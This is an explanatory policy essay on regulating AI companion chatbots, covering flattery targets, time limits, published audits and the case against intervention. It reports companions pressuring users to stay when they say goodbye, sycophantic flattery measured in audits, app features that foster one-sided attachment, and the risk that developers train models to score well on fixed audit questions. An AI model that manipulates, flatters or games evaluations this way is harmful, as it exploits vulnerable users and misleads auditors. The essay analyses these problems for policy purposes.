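In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, asked the state's legislators for requirements that are objective, testable and tied to concrete features. A rule that lets companions pressure users to stay after no more than 1% of audited goodbyes would nearly meet that request. Regulators would still need evidence that banning the behaviour helps real users, for example from a trial that removes it for half of them.

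### Common targets

A target for the whole industry could reduce flattery in small annual steps, as Britain's targets did with salt in bread. That might spare users the shock of a sudden change.

Even without a common target, newer models in Weilnhammer's study generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok models did not. A target would matter most for companies whose models are not already improving, and Britain's experience with sugar suggests that a voluntary one would not change their models much.

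Companies and regulators would first have to agree on how to measure flattery, because a model's score depends on which models are used to test it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in Weilnhammer's study, 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour and 10 means clearly harmful behaviour. In that test, Anthropic models played the user and scored the replies. When the researchers used an OpenAI model for both roles instead, Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest but would have missed a fixed target of 1.5 that it met in the first test. Auditors would also have to change the test questions regularly, or developers could train their models to do well on those questions alone.

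### Time limits for minors and adults

Limits on food marketing to children are based on the idea that children are worse than adults at judging what is good for them. Allcott and colleagues think this may also be true for digital products. Teenagers may not have settled views about how much use is good for them, so they may not want to set limits for themselves. Parents could set the limits for them.

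To judge such limits, researchers would have to measure teenagers' total use across apps and check whether those who had relied on a companion for support found it elsewhere.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends better parental controls instead of age checks and blanket bans. Ambrose warns that differing state laws would be hard for companies to follow and could cut children off from useful tools. Parental controls let families set different limits, but they help least when parents are absent or uninterested, and the children of those parents may rely on companions most.

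Self-set limits suit adults because the problem varies so much between people. In the survey for Allcott's experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. A uniform limit would bother the first group to help the second. A rule requiring companions to regularly invite users to set their own limit would let people choose.

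The limit also can't be too easy to override. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants to limits they could extend at once, limits they could extend after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or limits they could not extend. The team is still working out which design is best. A short wait may be enough if temptation passes quickly, and it would still let someone in real distress come back. Unlike a limit on Instagram, a limit on a companion would also need an exception for a crisis.

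### Published audits

When American companies had to list trans fat on food labels, many removed it from their products before any national ban. Published audits could put similar pressure on companion makers, but only if users, journalists or app stores paid attention. Britain published its progress on reducing sugar, but most food categories still missed the target by a wide margin.

Researchers have begun this work without any legal requirement. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, evaluated the five most popular companion apps by hand, looking for features that encourage one-sided attachment or may manipulate users. A manual review can catch tricks in an app's screens and payments that a test of the chatbot's text would miss. But it is slow, and its findings can soon go out of date if a company changes its app.

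Automated judges are faster but make mistakes. In *CompanionSim* (2026), researchers instructed chatbots to show particular companion behaviours in 2,100 simulated conversations, and an automated judge found the intended behaviour in 84% of them. In some of the other 16%, the chatbot may not have followed its instructions. But if the judge missed 16% of manipulative farewells and raised no false alarms, an app with a true rate of 50% would score 42%.

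Audits may also matter in court. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million. If a public audit showed that an app kept users from leaving, its maker would find it hard to claim later that it hadn't known.

Audits are the best of the six policies to start with, because levies, labels, targets and most bans depend on the same measurements. Users would also lose nothing from audits if the worry turns out to be exaggerated. But nobody has yet proved that an app with a bad score leaves real users worse off. Companies have the data to test this, and Allcott and colleagues argue that the law should let independent researchers use such data, with privacy protections.

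### The case against intervening

Critics of regulation can accept most of this evidence and still object that adults are entitled to spend their evenings as they like, and that taxing conversation interferes in private life more than taxing cola does. One common argument for regulating social media is that people may stay on Instagram because their friends are there, even if everyone would prefer to leave. This argument is weaker for AI companions, because someone who gives one up does not lose touch with their friends.

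Lonely people could lose the most if a levy or a ban removed the warmth that relieves loneliness, because they have few alternatives. People with busy social lives would barely notice. In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, the researchers Pataranutaporn and Mahari ask whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI system when for many "the alternative is nothing at all". This lack of alternatives is a reason both to worry about exploitation and not to take the companion away.

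Regulating some companions more strictly than others could limit the damage. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, finds that the harms and benefits people describe differ with the companion's role, and suggests stricter rules for high-risk roles such as romantic partners. Regulators could identify a product's role more easily than a user's vulnerability. But people who post on Reddit are not typical users, and a companion can change from friend to partner within a single conversation.

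Compliance costs also favour large companies. Suppose an audit costs $200,000, another invented figure. That would be $20 per user for an app with 10,000 users, but 0.04 cents per user for an assistant with 500 million. A regulator could run the tests itself and fund them with a fee based on companies' revenue, instead of exempting small companies as California does.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) replies that critics often call comprehensive regulation a "ban" when it is not one. That is fair for a rule against manipulative farewells but less so for a rule against emotional intimacy, which would take away much of what companion users want. The charge of paternalism is also weakest for the farewell rule, because that rule applies only after the user has decided to leave, whereas a tax on minutes substitutes the government's judgement about how long to chat for the user's.
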